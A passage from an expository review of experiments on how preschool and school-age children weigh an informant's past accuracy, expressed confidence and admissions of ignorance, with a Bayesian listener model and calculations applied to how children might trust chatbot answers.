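Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig, in *Preschoolers’ Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, however, cite work in which preschoolers refused to learn from a speaker who had been inaccurate, even when they had no accurate speaker for comparison. Whether a preschooler doubts a lone informant probably depends on details of the task, such as how obvious the mistakes are and how easy it is to disagree.

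Slightly older children do better when they find out the truth each time. In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant’s ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2016), 120 children aged four to seven played four rounds of a game. In each round, a woman looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker, the child chose a cup, and then everyone saw where the sticker was. She was wrong once, in the first, second or third round. The researchers told the children beforehand that they were free to choose the cup she hadn't named.

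At the start, children followed her more often than chance. If her first claim was false, they mostly went against her on the next one. After one right claim and one wrong one, they followed her at chance, and after two right out of three they trusted her as much as they had at the start. Two right out of two raised their trust above that starting level. So children used both her errors and her successes. A child who counted only errors would come to distrust a chatbot just because it answers so many questions that its errors add up.

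Half of the children also heard her say, "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake." The apology made them more likely to think her mistake was an accident, but it did not affect whether they believed her next time. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, found that three- to five-year-olds excused a puppet's earlier mistakes if it had lacked the information to get the answer right. So if a chatbot misidentifies a beetle and a blurred photo really was the cause, telling the child about the blur may be more useful than apologizing.

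Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) report in *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty* that children's bias toward testimony persists beyond the preschool years when they are unsure.

### Checking more after hearing something false

Children can also respond to an unreliable source by checking what it tells them. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, gave 60 children an electronic book with ten statements about animals. Half heard only true statements, and the other half heard some false ones. All of them then heard the claim that every zorpy, a kind of alien, has exactly three eyes under its glasses. They could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether the claim was true.

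Children who had heard only true statements checked an average of 2.2 zorpies, while those who had heard falsehoods checked 6.6. The second average is high partly because some children checked all 20. The typical difference was about one zorpy, and it remained when the researchers limited the influence of the children who checked the most.

In a second study with 62 children, the share of false statements ranged from 0% to 80%, and children heard each statement as a search result in a different voice. Children checked more as the share of false statements rose, and this effect was stronger in older children, especially the seven-year-olds. The children seem to have judged the results as a whole, since they couldn't attribute the errors to one speaker.

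The zorpy claim was true, so extra checking found nothing. If 2 of the 20 zorpies had been exceptions, a child who checked two would have found at least one exception with probability

$$1 - \frac{18 \times 17}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.19.$$

Checking three raises this to 28%, and checking seven to 59%. Orticio and colleagues ran a larger simulation using the numbers of zorpies that children actually checked, and concluded that the extra checking would help children catch false claims.

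They argue that removing every falsehood from children's media may dull children's scepticism. This doesn't justify having a children's chatbot slip in deliberate mistakes, because a child who missed one would go on believing a falsehood the company had planted on purpose. The chatbot could instead announce a game in which two of the next five animal facts are wrong and the child has to find them. This gives the child practice without deceiving anyone, although it might teach children to be careful only during the game.

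### A fluent source whose mistakes the child cannot see

The children in the zorpy experiments could usually tell which animal facts were false. They judged 8.4 out of 10 statements correctly even in the less reliable version of the first study. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot because it is likely to be most accurate on the everyday subjects a child already knows.

Imagine that a child asks a chatbot 100 questions. Ten are about things the child can check, and the chatbot gets 99% of questions like these right. The other 90 are about planets, medicines and extinct animals, and it gets 90% of those right. The chance that the child sees no mistakes at all is

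$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90,$$

while about nine of the answers the child can't check will be false. Nine children out of ten would therefore see a perfect record. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, a perfect record was the only kind that three-year-olds reliably acted on, and Orticio and colleagues found the least checking among children who had heard nothing false. These children would be using the evidence they have quite sensibly, and would still trust the chatbot too much on the subjects where it is weakest.

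A child who does see a mistake could trust the chatbot too little. If three-year-olds stop trusting people after one error, they may trust a chatbot that is right 90% of the time no more than an older brother who makes things up. Older children would probably forgive the mistake if they saw enough correct answers afterwards.

A chatbot could give children a more representative record of its accuracy by telling them when it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong. Some evidence suggests that five-year-olds could use these corrections. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* reports an experiment in which two women gave the same new name to different objects before the children knew how accurate either woman was. The children then saw one woman name familiar things correctly and the other name them wrongly. Of the 37 children who settled on one object, 29 chose the one that the accurate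 woman had pointed out earlier. However, these children had seen the mistakes for themselves, whereas they would have to take a chatbot's word for its own corrections.

Tracking who has been right is easier in laboratory tasks than at home. The mistakes are obvious, the child sees them within minutes, and there are rarely more than four or five to remember. It is also strange for an adult to call a brush a plate, and children may take it as a joke or a lie. A chatbot that puts a dinosaur in the wrong period gives them no such clue. Experimenters also often make children choose between two answers, so a child's choice doesn't show whether they were certain or guessing.

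It is also unclear how children come to prefer the accurate speaker. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* cautions that children in the 2004 experiment might have learned to associate one speaker with being wrong without reasoning about her reliability. Some five-year-olds clearly do reason about it. In the experiment on earlier claims, 16 of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object gave her reliability as their reason.

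These studies draw on a narrow range of children. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* covers 45 studies published between 2008 and 2018, 27 of them from the United States. Of the 33 that reported ethnicity and social class, most had mainly white, middle-class samples. Only 11 of the 45 used a single informant, the arrangement closest to a child asking a chatbot. Three used informants such as computers, simple drawn figures or Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and researchers have since tried the same method with robots.

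## Experiments on how children read confidence, hesitation and admitted ignorance

At about age two, children begin to consider how sure an informant sounds, even if they have never caught that informant in a mistake. By five and a half, most will side with a hesitant speaker who has been right over a confident one who has been wrong. Children find it much harder to judge whether someone's confidence matches what that person knows, and even seven- and eight-year-olds seem to give speakers little credit for hesitating at the right moments. This is a problem for chatbots, because children may also give them little credit for well-calibrated hedges.

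### Noticing that a speaker is unsure

People show confidence by saying "I know", speaking briskly and nodding, and uncertainty by saying "I guess", ending on a rising pitch and shrugging. Birch, Akmal and Frampton (2010) found that even two-year-olds were more likely to copy what a person did with an object if her body language was confident. This early skill may be fragile. Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) tested 80 two- and three-year-olds in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, but the children did too poorly for the researchers to tell how they understood confidence.

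Children start to use verbal cues to a speaker's certainty a little later. Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001) found that three- and four-year-olds paid attention to whether a speaker claimed to know which toy a new word referred to. Chris Moore and colleagues had two puppets name different boxes as the one holding some candy, one using the word "know" and the other "think". Four- and five-year-olds usually chose the box named by the puppet that said "know".

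A child who trusts "know" over "think" can rank the two words but may not understand how much doubt a hedge conveys. "Probably" should leave a listener surer than "might", and both should leave some doubt. A child could win the candy game every time by following whichever puppet said "know", but that rule doesn't help when a chatbot says "probably" and there is no other speaker to compare it with.

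Hesitation can also stop a child from learning something true. *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know* (Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh, 2022) describes recordings of brain activity in children learning new words. A four-year-old who hears a word taught confidently can learn it in one go. If the teacher says "hmm, I'm not sure, I think this is called...", the child remembers the event but doesn't learn the word. This caution is sensible if the word is wrong, but if a chatbot is 70% sure of a bird's name and hesitates as plainly as that teacher, a child may fail to learn a name that is probably right.

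It isn't clear that a chatbot's hedge would have this effect. In most of these experiments the unsure speaker showed doubt in several ways at once, with a puzzled face, a shrug and an "I guess". Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, say they combined the signals so that children would pick up at least some of them, and leave the question of which ones matter to later research. When a voice assistant reads "I think it's a wren" in the same even tone as everything else, the words are the child's only sign of doubt.

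Some hedges express uncertainty about the world rather than the speaker's own uncertainty. Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh report an experiment in which five-year-olds watched objects switch on a music machine. Black objects always worked, yellow ones never did, red ones worked 66% of the time and white ones 33%. Children who heard that red ones make it go and white ones do not were later confused about how the red and white objects differed from the black and yellow ones. Those who heard that "maybe the red ones sometimes make it go" were not confused. The children had also seen the machine work, so the wording only had to fit what they saw. Still, when the uncertainty lies in the world, a chatbot may do better to say "sometimes" than "I'm not sure". For a child, "Some dogs are scared of fireworks" is more informative and accurate than "I think dogs are scared of fireworks".

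Children seem to respond more to a speaker's current confidence than to her earlier hesitation. Juteau and colleagues showed 51 four- and five-year-olds two women naming pictures of familiar things, one confidently and the other hesitantly. The children couldn't see the pictures, so they couldn't tell who was right. The women then gave different made-up names for unfamiliar objects. For half of the children, each woman kept her original manner, and for the rest, the women swapped. Children accepted the currently confident woman's name 75% of the time when the women had kept their manner and 71% when they had swapped, a difference well within chance. On the first object after the swap, 81% of children accepted the newly confident woman's name.

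If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" about a beetle, a four-year-old probably won't doubt its next answer about the moon. This is mostly good for chatbots that hedge, but it also leaves children vulnerable to one that hedges once and then makes something up with complete confidence.

### When the confident speaker has been wrong

When a confident speaker is less accurate than a hesitant one, a child has to decide whether confidence or accuracy matters more. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch tested this with 96 four- and five-year-olds. Half of the children first watched two women talk about four familiar animals. One woman said, with a satisfied look and a raised finger, that whales live in the ground, while the other shrugged and guessed that they live in the water. The women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, such as whether a fish was a lanternfish or a paddlefish, and each kept her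 earlier manner. The other half of the children saw only the unfamiliar animals, so they could judge the women only by how sure each one seemed.

Children who knew nothing about the confident woman's past accuracy sided with her on 58.8% of trials and with the hesitant woman on about two in five. Those who had heard the confident woman get the familiar animals wrong sided with her on 40.5%. Both percentages differ from chance, but not by much.

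In the second group, children's choices changed quickly with age. Those from just over four to five years and one month sided with the confident woman 49% of the time, which is about chance, while those from five years and two months to nearly six did so 32% of the time. On average, children followed her on 0.08 fewer of the four trials for each extra month of age, or almost one fewer trial for each extra year. In the group without a history, age made no difference.

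Of the 48 children who saw the history, 35 could say afterwards which woman had been right. The shift with age remained when Brosseau-Liard and colleagues left out the children who couldn't, so forgetting alone doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest that four-year-olds either don't yet know that accuracy is the better guide, or know it but can't resist someone who sounds sure. If the second explanation is right, telling a four-year-old "this app is often wrong" may not help much while the app is talking confidently.

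The older children's success also has a limit, because each woman was consistent and a child needed to remember only that one of them was usually wrong. A chatbot is confident and right on some questions, confident and wrong on others, and hesitant on still others.

### Judging whether confidence is deserved

In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) told five- and six-year-olds and adults about two witnesses who saw someone hit a ball through a window. The first said she knew it was sunny, knew the ball was red and knew that Tyler hit it. The second knew it was sunny, thought maybe the ball was blue, and knew that Kenny hit it. Both children and adults tended to believe the first witness, who was sure of everything.

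The researchers then revealed that it had been sunny and that the ball was white, so each witness had been right once and wrong once. But the first had claimed to know both answers, while the second had claimed to know only the one she got right. Since both claimed to know who hit the ball, the second was now more likely to be right about it. Adults switched to her, but children stayed with the first.

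In a further experiment, Tenney and colleagues had adults do a second task while they judged the witnesses. The adults lost this ability and, like the children, believed whoever had been more confident overall. An adult asking a chatbot about a rash while getting children into the car may likewise judge its hedges no better than a five-year-old would.

The largest study of the same ability had a more hopeful result. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, tested 502 children aged three to twelve. The children watched videos in which a man asked two women what was inside four closed boxes. One woman always answered confidently ("It's a rabbit for sure!") and the other hesitantly ("maybe a puppy?"). Some children saw both women look inside first, so the confident one had good reason for her confidence. Others saw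 that neither had looked, so the confident one was bluffing. Children in a trial run had excused the bluffer by suggesting that she must have peeked, so in the study itself the experimenter said after each box that both women were wrong.

Both women then looked at pictures of strange animals and named them confidently. This is how often children chose the woman who had been firm before, either by accepting her name for an animal or by picking her to ask about another one:

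| Age | Both women had looked in the boxes | Neither had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 and over | 55% | 51% |

Only children aged five and over responded to whether the women had looked, and the effect was small. These children stopped preferring the woman who had bluffed, but they did not come to prefer the one who had hesitated for good reason.

Asking who was "smarter" produced a larger difference. When both women had looked, the probability that a child called the firm one smarter was about 72% (odds of 2.51 to 1). When neither had looked, it was about 54% (odds of 1.15 to 1, or 0.46 times as high). The two groups began to differ at about 4.8 years, and older children increasingly called the hesitant woman smarter when neither had looked. Children may therefore be able to say who better judges her own knowledge before they make much use of that judgment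 in deciding whom to believe.

In a second experiment, with 84 children aged four to eight, both women were equally confident, but only one was allowed to look in the boxes. Later, when both could see the new animals, children chose the one who had looked earlier on 58% of trials, and 73% of the children called her smarter. The four-year-olds' result was also statistically significant, but only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the expected direction.

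In a third experiment, with 76 children aged five to eight, both women hesitated, although one had looked and should have known the answer. Only the woman who hadn't looked was justified in hesitating. Children showed no preference between them when choosing whom to learn from, and the seven- and eight-year-olds did no better than the younger children. Birch and colleagues conclude that children learn to distrust unjustified confidence by about four but don't appreciate justified hesitation until some time after eight.

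The second part of that conclusion is less secure than the first, and Birch and colleagues urge caution. A woman who hesitates after looking may have seen a blurry or unfamiliar picture, so children may have been right not to count it against her. The first experiment was also easier to get right. When both women were confident, a child could choose the better-calibrated one simply by remembering which of them had looked and thinking of her as knowledgeable. When both hesitated, the same habit would lead the child to the worse-calibrated woman. An average near 50% could therefore reflect a mix of children who appreciated justified hesitation and children who just liked the woman who had looked.

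### Why the studies disagree

Tenney and colleagues found that five- and six-year-olds ignored calibration, while Birch and colleagues found some use of it at four or five. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues review this conflict in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*. They list Fobert and colleagues (2024) and Bridgers and colleagues (2016) among the studies in which children did not use calibration. In their own study, four-year-olds tracked accuracy but not calibration. They also cite Fobert and colleagues for the finding that children increasingly disregard a confident speaker who contradicts an accurate but hesitant one. These findings are consistent if children learn to track whether a speaker is right before they learn to track whether her confidence matches her accuracy.

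Birch and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differ from those of Tenney and colleagues. The children in their study saw four examples of each woman's behaviour, whereas the children who heard about the broken window had only one statement, about the colour of the ball, to tell the witnesses apart by. The timing also differed. A child can see that a woman hasn't looked in a box at the moment she claims to know what is inside, but the children judging the witnesses learned the colour of the ball only later and had to remember how sure each witness had been about it.

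Children's liking for confidence probably matters as well. In the window story, the better-calibrated witness was also less confident, so children had to overcome that liking to choose her. In Birch and colleagues' second experiment, both women were equally confident, and even four-year-olds did fairly well. In their first experiment, where the better-calibrated one was less confident, the best result at any age was no preference. Huh and colleagues found something similar when they asked preschoolers whose opinion to trust about the best ice-cream shop. Children believed a confident speaker over a cautious one when both were well informed, but had no preference when both were only partly informed.

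The findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. None of these studies found that five- and six-year-olds preferred to learn from someone who had hesitated in the right places over someone more confident throughout. At best, the children stopped favouring the confident speaker. The positive results also depended on a very easy clue. Preschoolers understand that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it, but they can't see what information a chatbot lacks.

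A child using a chatbot is in much the same position as the children judging the witnesses. The chatbot hedges some claims and states others plainly, and the child finds out which were true days later, if at all. To learn that its hedges mean something, the child would have to remember which answers were hedged and then find out which were wrong. When a chatbot corrects an earlier answer, it should therefore mention how sure it was at the time, as in "Yesterday I said I was only guessing about the egg, and I guessed wrong."

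### "I don't know" compared with "I think so"

A chatbot that can't identify a bird in a photo could admit ignorance ("I don't know") or give a hedged answer ("I think it's a wren"). Both can be honest, but a child who hears the admission only has to notice that there is no answer, while one who hears the hedged answer has to remember the name and also keep some doubt about it.

Preschoolers are fairly forgiving of admitted ignorance. Kushnir and Koenig (2017) showed some three- and four-year-olds an adult who said she didn't know the names of familiar objects such as a ball, a book and a cup. Others saw an adult who confidently gave wrong names, calling the ball a shoe. Children were willing to learn more words from the woman who had admitted ignorance, but they stopped believing the one who had been wrong. According to Kushnir and colleagues, they wouldn't trust her about where a toy was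 hidden, even when they knew she could help them find it.

Kushnir and colleagues take this as a lesson for public health officials, who risk losing more trust by being confidently wrong than by saying they aren't sure. The experiment only partly supports that, because the woman who lost the children's trust was both confident and wrong, while the one who kept it had said nothing false. The result doesn't show how children would treat someone who hedges a wrong answer, as a chatbot sometimes will. Bridgers and colleagues tested that case and found that four-year-olds didn't reliably treat a wrong guess more leniently than a wrong answer given with certainty. Hedging may therefore do little to preserve a young child's trust in a chatbot when its answer turns out to be false.

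Children can trust a speaker less for admitting ignorance when there is someone else to ask. Koenig and Harris found that three-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to one who admitted ignorance. Varhol and colleagues tested a less impressive alternative, a woman who sat with her phone and said only things like "Hi" and "Fine". They showed 41 children, aged three and a half to nearly five, this woman and another who said she didn't know the words for a ball, a cup and a shoe. Children chose the woman who had admitted ignorance only 32% of the time for the names of new objects, both when asking and when accepting an answer. For the objects' uses, they chose her 46% of the time when asking and 51% when accepting an answer.

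When the two women gave different names, children who didn't accept the name from the woman who had shown ignorance said they weren't sure or made up their own name about as often as they chose the other woman's. Her ignorance may have made them doubt that anyone had the answer, or feel free to invent one.

The children's doubts about the woman who admitted she couldn't name a ball didn't spread much beyond names. They trusted her on where a toy was hidden about as often as chance would predict, gave her about half of their stickers, and were evenly split on which woman knew more. They neither admired nor disliked her for admitting ignorance. Not knowing the word for a ball is very odd in an adult, so a chatbot that can't identify a rare beetle would probably lose less trust than she did, though the experiment didn't test admissions of ignorance about anything difficult.

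For the youngest users, then, "I don't know" is safer than "I think" when a mistake would matter, because it doesn't rely on the child noticing the doubt in a hedge. The child is also likely to come back with other questions.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Sometimes an expert has to answer "I don't know." Nobody knows, for example, how many leaves are on all the trees in a national park, and anyone who gives an exact number is making it up. In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) use the term "virtuous ignorance" for admitting that something can't be known. They gave children the role of detectives who had to work out which of two supposed experts was better. For each question, one expert gave an exact number and the other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely."

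For questions with exact answers, such as how many keys a piano has, every age group mostly chose the expert who gave the number. For the impossible questions, kindergarteners, who were about five and a half, chose the expert who admitted ignorance only 28% of the time. First graders did so 27% of the time, second and third graders 47%, fourth to sixth graders 74% and adults 90%.

The younger children could tell that a question would be very hard to answer and still believe someone who claimed to know the answer. In a second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues first asked children to rate how difficult it would be to find out similar things, on a scale from 1 to 900. Five- and six-year-olds gave the impossible questions an average of 557 and the possible ones 371. They then chose the expert who admitted ignorance on only 24% of the impossible questions, and seven- and eight-year-olds did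 so on 43%. Once the researchers accounted for age, children who rated the impossible questions as harder were no more likely to choose that expert.

Kominsky and colleagues suspect that young children struggle to combine what they know about the question with how confident the expert sounds, or to resist that confidence. A five-year-old who wants an answer may also think that an expert who gives any number is better than one who gives none. Birch and colleagues point out that nine-year-olds may have chosen the person who admitted ignorance only to avoid the one who made an absurd claim.

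The journal version of this study (2016) added questions about the future. *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, by Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, summarises its result as a change at around nine years of age. Children seem to start preferring modest people slightly earlier. Hagá and Olson (2017) compared children's views of intellectually humble people and arrogant ones, who were overconfident in their beliefs. Gelpí and colleagues report that children of seven and over thought the humble people were nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from, while younger children had no consistent preference. A seven-year-old may like modest speakers in general and still believe one who gives an exact number of leaves.

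Exact figures are a particular risk with language models, which can produce a fifteen-digit number as easily as a two-digit one. Hedging the figure is unlikely to help a six-year-old who prefers the exact answer. A better answer would leave out the number and explain why, as in "Nobody can count them all, because leaves keep growing and falling." Kominsky and colleagues didn't test admissions of ignorance that gave no reason, but they expect the reason to matter because people who know nothing about a subject also say "I don't know."

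### Ages and abilities

The ages below show roughly when groups of children first succeeded. Many children in a successful group still fail, and in some of these studies a 58% preference counts as success. Even if a chatbot had a user's age, it would therefore have little evidence of how that child interprets hedged statements.

| What the child does | Rough age | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
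| Copies a person who looks confident more than one who looks unsure | 2 | Birch, Akmal and Frampton; Juteau and colleagues got unclear results at 2–3 |
| Responds to a speaker's claim to know a word | 3–4 | Sabbagh and Baldwin |
| Keeps learning from someone who admitted ignorance | 3–4 | Kushnir and Koenig; weaker for the same kind of question when someone else is available (Varhol and colleagues) |
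| Follows "know" over "think" | 4–5 | Moore and colleagues; shows the order of the words, not how much doubt each conveys |
| Judges a speaker by present rather than past confidence | 4–5 | Juteau and colleagues |
| Sides with a hesitant speaker who was right over a confident one who was wrong | Just over 5 | Brosseau-Liard and colleagues; each speaker was always right or always wrong |
| Trusts confidence less when the speaker has no basis for it | Disputed | From 4–5 in Birch and colleagues; not at 5–6 in Tenney and colleagues, nor in busy adults |
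| Prefers humble people to arrogant ones | 7 | Hagá and Olson |
| Gives credit for hesitating only when information is missing | After 8 | Birch and colleagues; rests on a single experiment that found no preference |
| Prefers "that can't be known" to an impossible exact answer | 9–10 | Kominsky and colleagues; the speaker also gave a reason |

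## Mathematical models of the listener

Adults who judged two witnesses to a broken window ended up trusting the one whose confidence had matched her accuracy. By the same reasoning, if two people are wrong but only one admitted she was guessing, she is more believable when both later say they are sure. Gelpí and colleagues modeled this reasoning mathematically and tested whether adults and young children follow it. Adults do, but three- and four-year-olds don't seem to consider whether a speaker knows her own limits.

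### What the model assumes

The listener in the model hears a woman say which blocks will make a machine play music and how sure she is, then watches someone try the blocks. The model describes the woman with five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, $G$ | She usually knows about this kind of thing | $G=1$ with probability $\kappa$ |
| Self-knowledge, $S$ | She can tell what she knows from what she doesn't | $S=1$ with probability $\eta$ |
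| Specific knowledge, $K$ | She knows about this particular block | $\tau$ if $G=1$, and $1-\tau$ if $G=0$ |
| Report, $R$ | What she says about the block | Right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if $K=1$, and 1/2 if $K=0$ |
| Expressed confidence, $Q$ | "I know" or "I'm guessing" | Matches $K$ with probability $1-\delta$ if $S=1$, and 1/2 if $S=0$ |

A woman without self-knowledge says "I know" half the time, whether or not she knows. $G$ and $S$ stay the same from one claim to the next, so the listener can learn about her future claims from her past ones.

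The listener can't observe $G$, $S$ or $K$ directly and has to infer them from the data $D$, which consist of her reports, her expressed confidence and how often each block worked ($E$). If $W$ stands for whether a block really is a good one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(G,S \mid D) \propto P(G)\,P(S)\prod_{\text{blocks}}\;\sum_{K,W} P(W)\,P(K \mid G)\,P(R \mid K,W)\,P(Q \mid K,S)\,P(E \mid W).$$

For each block, the sum covers every combination of what the woman might have known and how good the block might be. A wrong "I know" could come from someone who knew but misspoke, or from someone who only thought she knew.

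Gelpí and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the model. A listener without $G$ treats each claim separately, so they don't take the woman's mistake about one block as evidence that she is ignorant about the next. A listener without $S$ assumes that people who say they know usually do. They can conclude that the woman misspoke or is generally ignorant, but not that her "I know" means little.

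### The block-and-machine task

The task comes from *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* by Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015, in print 2016). They tested 102 children, nearly all aged four, in two experiments. A woman brought out two blocks and said that one almost always made the machine go and the other almost never did. She told some children that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew. She told others that she had never played with them and was just going to guess.

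Some children chose a block straight away. For the others, the woman left the room and a second experimenter tried both blocks, using a hidden switch to make the results contradict her. The woman then came back with two new blocks and told all of these children that she knew which was better. This is how many children chose the block she recommended:

| When the child chose | She had said "I know" | She had said "I'm guessing" |
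|---|---|---|
| Before seeing either block tried | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| After her block worked 2 times in 6 and the other 2 times in 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| New blocks, after that mixed evidence | 10 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| After her block worked 0 times in 6 and the other 6 times in 6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| New blocks, after that clear evidence | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The children noticed the woman's confidence, and when the evidence was mixed, they were much quicker to drop her advice if she had only been guessing. They also noticed her mistake. Only 43 of 70 followed her advice about the new blocks, whereas all 16 children who heard her say "I know" before she had made any mistake followed her advice. But they trusted her new claim about equally whether she had been wrongly sure or had admitted to guessing.

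With only 16 to 19 children in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. Bridgers and colleagues also suggest that, when the evidence was mixed, children may have blamed a fault in the machine. That explanation is less plausible when one block always failed and the other always worked, but the two groups' results were identical then too.

### How adults and younger children did

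Gelpí and colleagues ran the task online with 296 adults, using cartoon characters. Before seeing any evidence, 97% chose the block recommended by a confident character, and 79% chose the one recommended by a character who admitted to guessing.

Adults differed from the four-year-olds on the new blocks. After clear evidence against the character's first claim, the odds that they followed her new advice were 0.36 times as high if she had been confident as if she had been guessing. After mixed evidence, her confidence made no clear difference. The model explains this too, because a block that works twice in six tries might be a good block that failed by chance, in which case the confident character was right.

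In a second experiment, 277 adults rated the blocks instead of choosing one. When the character's first claim turned out to be right, her earlier confidence made no difference to how they rated her new recommendation. When that claim was wrong, they trusted her less if she had been confident.

In *Do I know that you know what you know?*, which introduced an earlier version of the model, Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues (2012) argue against the possibility that adults thought the confident character was lying. A listener who thinks a speaker is lying should favour the block the speaker advises against. But after clear evidence that the character had been wrong, adults still gave the new block she recommended an average of 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the other block.

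Gelpí and colleagues also tested 118 three-year-olds. Before seeing any evidence, 85% chose the woman's block. After clear evidence against it, 15% did, and after mixed evidence, 23% did. But when she returned with new blocks, about 80% followed her again. The children believed what they saw the machine do, but the evidence hardly affected their trust in the woman. Her confidence had no clear effect on their choices at any stage.

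Another experiment made the comparison easier for four-year-olds by using two women. Both recommended the same bad block, one saying she was sure and the other that she was guessing. They then recommended different blocks from a new pair, and both said they were sure. In an adult version, people tended to side with the woman who had been guessing, but the 49 children split about evenly. In another group, who heard two equally confident women disagree without seeing either make a mistake, 79% sided with whoever spoke first. A child who hears a chatbot's answer before a parent's might likewise side with the chatbot.

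### Which model fits which age

Gelpí and colleagues compared the models using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For adults in the first experiment, it favoured the full model over every reduced one by more than two million to one. The full model also did best in the second experiment, with parameter values fitted to the first.

For three-year-olds, the best model had no $S$. It beat the full model by about 26 to 1 but was nearly tied with a model that had neither $G$ nor $S$. For the four-year-olds in Bridgers and colleagues' study, the model without $S$ was also best, but it beat the full model by only about 3 to 1. In the task with two women, the model with neither $G$ nor $S$ did best, by about 40 to 1 or more. Gelpí and colleagues hadn't expected this result, and think it may be because all the models made similar predictions for that task.

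The evidence that four-year-olds ignore self-knowledge is weaker than the ranking suggests. The reduced models are special cases of the full model, so in principle the full model can rank below them only because of the penalty for its extra parameters. Adding $S$ didn't improve the predictions enough to offset that penalty, but some four-year-olds may still think about self-knowledge.

### What one mistake does to an adult's trust

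The best-fitting adult values were $\kappa = 0.98$, $\eta = 0.80$, $\tau = 0.96$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and Gelpí and colleagues had set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in advance. An adult with these values thinks nearly everyone is knowledgeable about blocks, but one person in five can't tell when they don't know something.

Suppose this adult hears a single claim and then finds out that it is false. The chance that a random speaker knows about a given block is

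$$0.98 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.04 \approx 0.942.$$

The speaker may have known and misspoken, with probability $0.942 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0094$, or guessed wrong, with probability $0.058 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0292$.

A speaker with self-knowledge says "I know" in 99% of the first kind of case and 1% of the second, so the probability that she is both confident and wrong is about 0.0096. For a speaker without self-knowledge, it is half of the total, or 0.0193. The adult's belief that the speaker has self-knowledge therefore falls from 0.80 to

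$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0096}{0.8 \times 0.0096 + 0.2 \times 0.0193} \approx 0.67.$$

If she had said she was guessing, the probability of what the adult heard would be about 0.0290 for a speaker with self-knowledge and still 0.0193 for one without. The adult's belief would then rise to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0290}{0.8 \times 0.0290 + 0.2 \times 0.0193} \approx 0.86.$$

In the actual task, the woman made a claim about each of the two blocks. If both claims turn out to be false, the same values give larger changes:

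| What the adult believes | Before any mistake | After two confident mistakes | After two admitted wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has self-knowledge | 80% | 21% | 93% |
| She is generally knowledgeable | 98% | 34% | 8% |
| Her next "I know" claim is right | 99% | 73% | 87% |

The woman who guessed now seems more ignorant, but the adult has more reason to believe her when she says she knows. If the adult has no concept of self-knowledge and everything else stays the same, the figures in the bottom row become 99% after the confident mistakes and 95% after the guesses. The adult then assumes that the confident woman knew the answers and misspoke, and trusts her slightly more than the one who admitted she was guessing. A chatbot with listeners like this would lose no trust by sounding sure of everything.

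The exact percentages depend on the fitted values, and Gelpí and colleagues note that a range of values fits about equally well. With Buchsbaum and colleagues' earlier values, the belief in self-knowledge starts at 93%. It would still move in the same directions, falling to 78% after one confident mistake and rising to 96% after one admitted wrong guess.

### When an answer helps the listener

If a listener can't make use of a hedge, a speaker may do better to say nothing. To work out when, we need to measure how far a belief is from the truth. The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real estimate. The score squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Brier added the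 squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the score ran from 0 to 2. The squared-error score used here is half of Brier's, a version now often used for yes-or-no questions.

The same score can measure what a listener ends up believing, although Brier used it only for forecasts. Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$, which is also the speaker's confidence, and the listener ends up with belief $b$. The error is $(1-b)^2$ if the claim is true and $b^2$ if it is false, so the expected error is

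$$p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2 = (b-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The speaker's words can change only $(b-p)^2$, which is zero when the listener's probability $b$ equals the speaker's probability $p$. The other term, $p(1-p)$, reflects the speaker's own uncertainty.

Now imagine a child who is 50% sure that hamsters can eat grapes and becomes 90% sure on hearing any answer that sounds like yes, with or without a hedge. Answering is better than silence when

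$$(0.9-p)^2 < (0.5-p)^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.7.$$

The threshold is halfway between the child's beliefs before and after the answer. If the chatbot is 60% sure, answering raises the expected error from 0.25 to 0.33. If it is 80% sure, answering lowers it to 0.17. At 70%, the confidence in the original hamster example, answering leaves the expected error unchanged.

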